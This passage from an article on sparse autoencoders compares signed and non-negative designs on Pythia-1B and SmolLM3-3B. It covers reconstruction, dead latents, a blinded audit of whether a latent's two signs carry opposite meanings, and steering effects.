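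The researchers compared a signed SAE with a wider non-negative one, which the other two studies did not do. They began with synthetic data in 512 dimensions, built from 128 axes whose coefficients could be positive or negative. With 128 latents each, the signed SAE had a squared error of 0.00996 and a non-negative gated SAE had an error of 0.01298. Doubling the gated SAE to 256 latents reduced its error to 0.00996, equal to that of the signed SAE.

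They then trained SAEs on the outputs of an MLP block and an attention block and on the residual stream, all from the middle of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The signed SAE had 16,384 latents, and the non-negative gated SAEs had either the same number or twice as many. All comparisons are at an average of 64 active latents. The table gives the share of variation explained by the signed SAE minus the share explained by the non-negative one. The last column estimates how many latents were alive in the signed SAE and in the double-width non-negative one, based on the published shares of dead latents (those that never fire).

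| Activations | Against same width | Against double width | Live latents, signed / double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, MLP | +0.017 | +0.016 | 16,400 / 8,600 |
| Pythia, attention | −0.008 | −0.008 | 7,000 / 2,600 |
| Pythia, residual stream | +0.0001 | +0.0005 | 16,400 / 15,000 |
| SmolLM3, MLP | +0.013 | +0.022 | 16,400 / 5,900 |
| SmolLM3, attention | −0.006 | −0.007 | 11,100 / 1,900 |
| SmolLM3, residual stream | −0.002 | −0.001 | 13,800 / 14,200 |

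The team concludes that a signed SAE can match a non-negative one of twice the width. The gap between the two was at most 0.008 at this level of sparsity. But in most cases, most of the wider SAE's latents were dead, and in five of the six cases it had fewer live latents than the signed SAE. On Pythia's MLP output, doubling the width added almost no live latents to the non-negative SAE, which had about 8,600 at either width. The experiment therefore shows that the signed design left fewer latents dead under this training recipe, but not how a signed SAE compares with a non-negative one that has twice as many live latents.

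A signed code doesn't guarantee better reconstruction. At the full width of 32,768 on Pythia's MLP output, the sign-aware SAE explained 74 percent of the variation, the non-negative gated SAE 71 percent and AbsTopK 67 percent, even though AbsTopK had no dead latents. The researchers kept AbsTopK's own type of encoder, so the two signed SAEs differ in more than their activation function. On SmolLM3's residual stream, the full-width sign-aware SAE's reconstruction collapsed at many sparsity settings, apparently because learning the thresholds destabilized training. Resetting the thresholds of dead latents prevented the collapse.

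### Opposed pairs in ordinary SAEs

If a model represents many contrasts along single directions, a trained non-negative SAE should contain many pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues say *AbsTopK* found such pairs in trained dictionaries, but *AbsTopK* infers them from the sign constraint and doesn't count them.

More direct evidence comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which studied latents that are active on an unusually large share of tokens. It found that these dense latents tend to form opposed pairs, with each pair reconstructing one direction of the residual stream. The researchers also removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left. Few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that the dense directions are present in the activations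 and are not merely an artifact of training. Some of the latents tracked a token's position in the text, and others carried information about parts of speech or the uncertainty of the model's next prediction.

A signed latent seems natural for this kind of quantity, which varies on both sides of a typical value and is rarely absent. In Dorrell's analysis of one-dimensional data, two opposed latents are likewise optimal unless the value is at its minimum more than half the time. But dense latents are exceptions in a sparse code. When 64 of 16,384 latents are active on an average token, the average latent is active on 0.4 percent of tokens. Pairs among dense latents are therefore weak evidence about the thousands of latents that respond to rarer, more specific things.

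### Do the two signs mean opposite things?

*AbsTopK* supports signed codes with examples of binary contrasts, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. Many features that people find in language models, such as French text or a particular person, can be absent but have no opposite. Subramanian and colleagues had made a similar point about word codes, arguing that people describe things by the features those things have. If the encoder permits negative coefficients, the negative side of a "French" latent may come to represent something unrelated, such as baseball.

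Wieciech and colleagues calculated what such sharing costs. Suppose two features never occur together, are equally common and have directions of length 1 with cosine c, where c is zero or negative. If one signed latent has to represent both, the best compromise direction loses a fraction

(1 + c)/2

of their squared length. Exact opposites lose nothing. Directions with a cosine of −0.5 lose a quarter, and perpendicular ones lose half. For "French" at (1, 0) and "baseball" at (0, 1), the best shared direction is (1, −1)/√2, and the latent reconstructs French as (0.5, −0.5). This is a poor reconstruction, but it can still be better than leaving one of the features out when latents are scarce. The formula also depends only on geometry, so two features with opposed directions can share a latent cheaply whether or not their meanings are opposed.

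The team ran a blinded audit to find out how often a latent's two sides make sense together. They sampled 150 latents that used both signs, 25 from each of the six sets of activations. For each side they collected 12 passages, eight from the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest, and removed anything that showed how strong the activation was. Two language models independently described each side and then classified the pair as coherent opposites, related in some other way, unrelated or unclear.

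Of 135 latents with a consensus verdict, only two had coherent opposites, or 1.5 percent. The judges considered the sides unrelated in 64 percent of cases. The controls gave very similar results:

| Passages compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two signs of a sign-aware latent | 64% |
| Two signs of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two nearly opposed latents of a non-negative gated SAE | 63% |
| Sides of different latents, paired at random | 65% |

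The two sides of a signed latent were thus no more related than sides taken from two different latents. One of the rare exceptions, in Pythia's residual stream, had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plurals on the other. Some of the most active latents, inspected separately, were also two-sided but are harder to name. One in Pythia's attention output responded to "Parent Revolution" on one side and to media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other.

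The judges' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They recognized a relation in only 75 percent of cases where both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent, though they identified all four of the clear oppositions included as a check. Many latents were also hard to interpret. Both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable for only 36 percent of latents, which would correspond to about 60 percent for a single side if the two sides were equally interpretable and independent of each other. The audit can't show whether that is better or worse than an ordinary SAE, because it did not score single non-negative latents in the same way.

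Most of the opposed pairs in the gated SAE were not halves of a recognizable concept, so joining each pair in one latent would not have restored one. This counts against the claim that non-negativity breaks up meaningful contrasts. The result for signed latents supports the worry that a latent's positive and negative sides can have unrelated meanings. Labeling only the positive side is common practice, but the label usually won't help a reader interpret a negative coefficient.

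### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

In response to their own audit, Wieciech and colleagues limited their claims for signed codes to efficient use of latents and control of the model in both directions. They point out that the training objective does not reward pairing concepts that people regard as opposites. Training instead pairs features by their statistics, and these pairs only occasionally match a contrast that has a name.

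The evidence for control comes from an experiment that set each latent to a strongly positive value, then to a strongly negative one, and compared the resulting changes in the model's next-token predictions. A score of 1 means the two edits had exactly opposite effects, and −1 means they had the same effect. Sign-aware latents averaged 0.83, and AbsTopK latents were in a similar range. Random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, apparently because pushing either way just disrupted the model. The nearly opposed pairs in the gated SAE scored between −0.38 and −0.71.

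The team describes a signed latent as a two-way dial, unlike a pair of non-negative latents. But if the directions in a pair were exact opposites, activating each in turn by the same amount would make the same two edits as raising and lowering a signed latent. The pairs' low scores therefore probably mean that their directions were only roughly opposite. A high score also doesn't require opposite meanings. If raising a latent makes French words more likely and baseball words less likely, and lowering it does the reverse, the latent scores close to 1 even though the two subjects are unrelated.

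The sign-aware design also shows what latents do when they are free to use either one sign or both. The team counted a latent as two-sided if each sign occurred on at least 32 tokens of held-out text and varied enough for a reliable measurement. By this standard, the share of two-sided latents in the 16,384-latent SAEs was:

| Activations | Pythia-1B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 28% | 77% |
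| Attention output | 14% | 32% |
| Residual stream | 48% | 8% |

In five of the six cases, most latents were dead or effectively one-sided, even though the encoder allowed both signs. Excluding the dead latents raises the two-sided shares for attention but leaves them below half. With AbsTopK at the same width, at least 90 percent of the latents used both signs in every case. The activations were the same, so the difference must come from the encoder and its training. Neither figure therefore measures how many of the model's own features have two sides.
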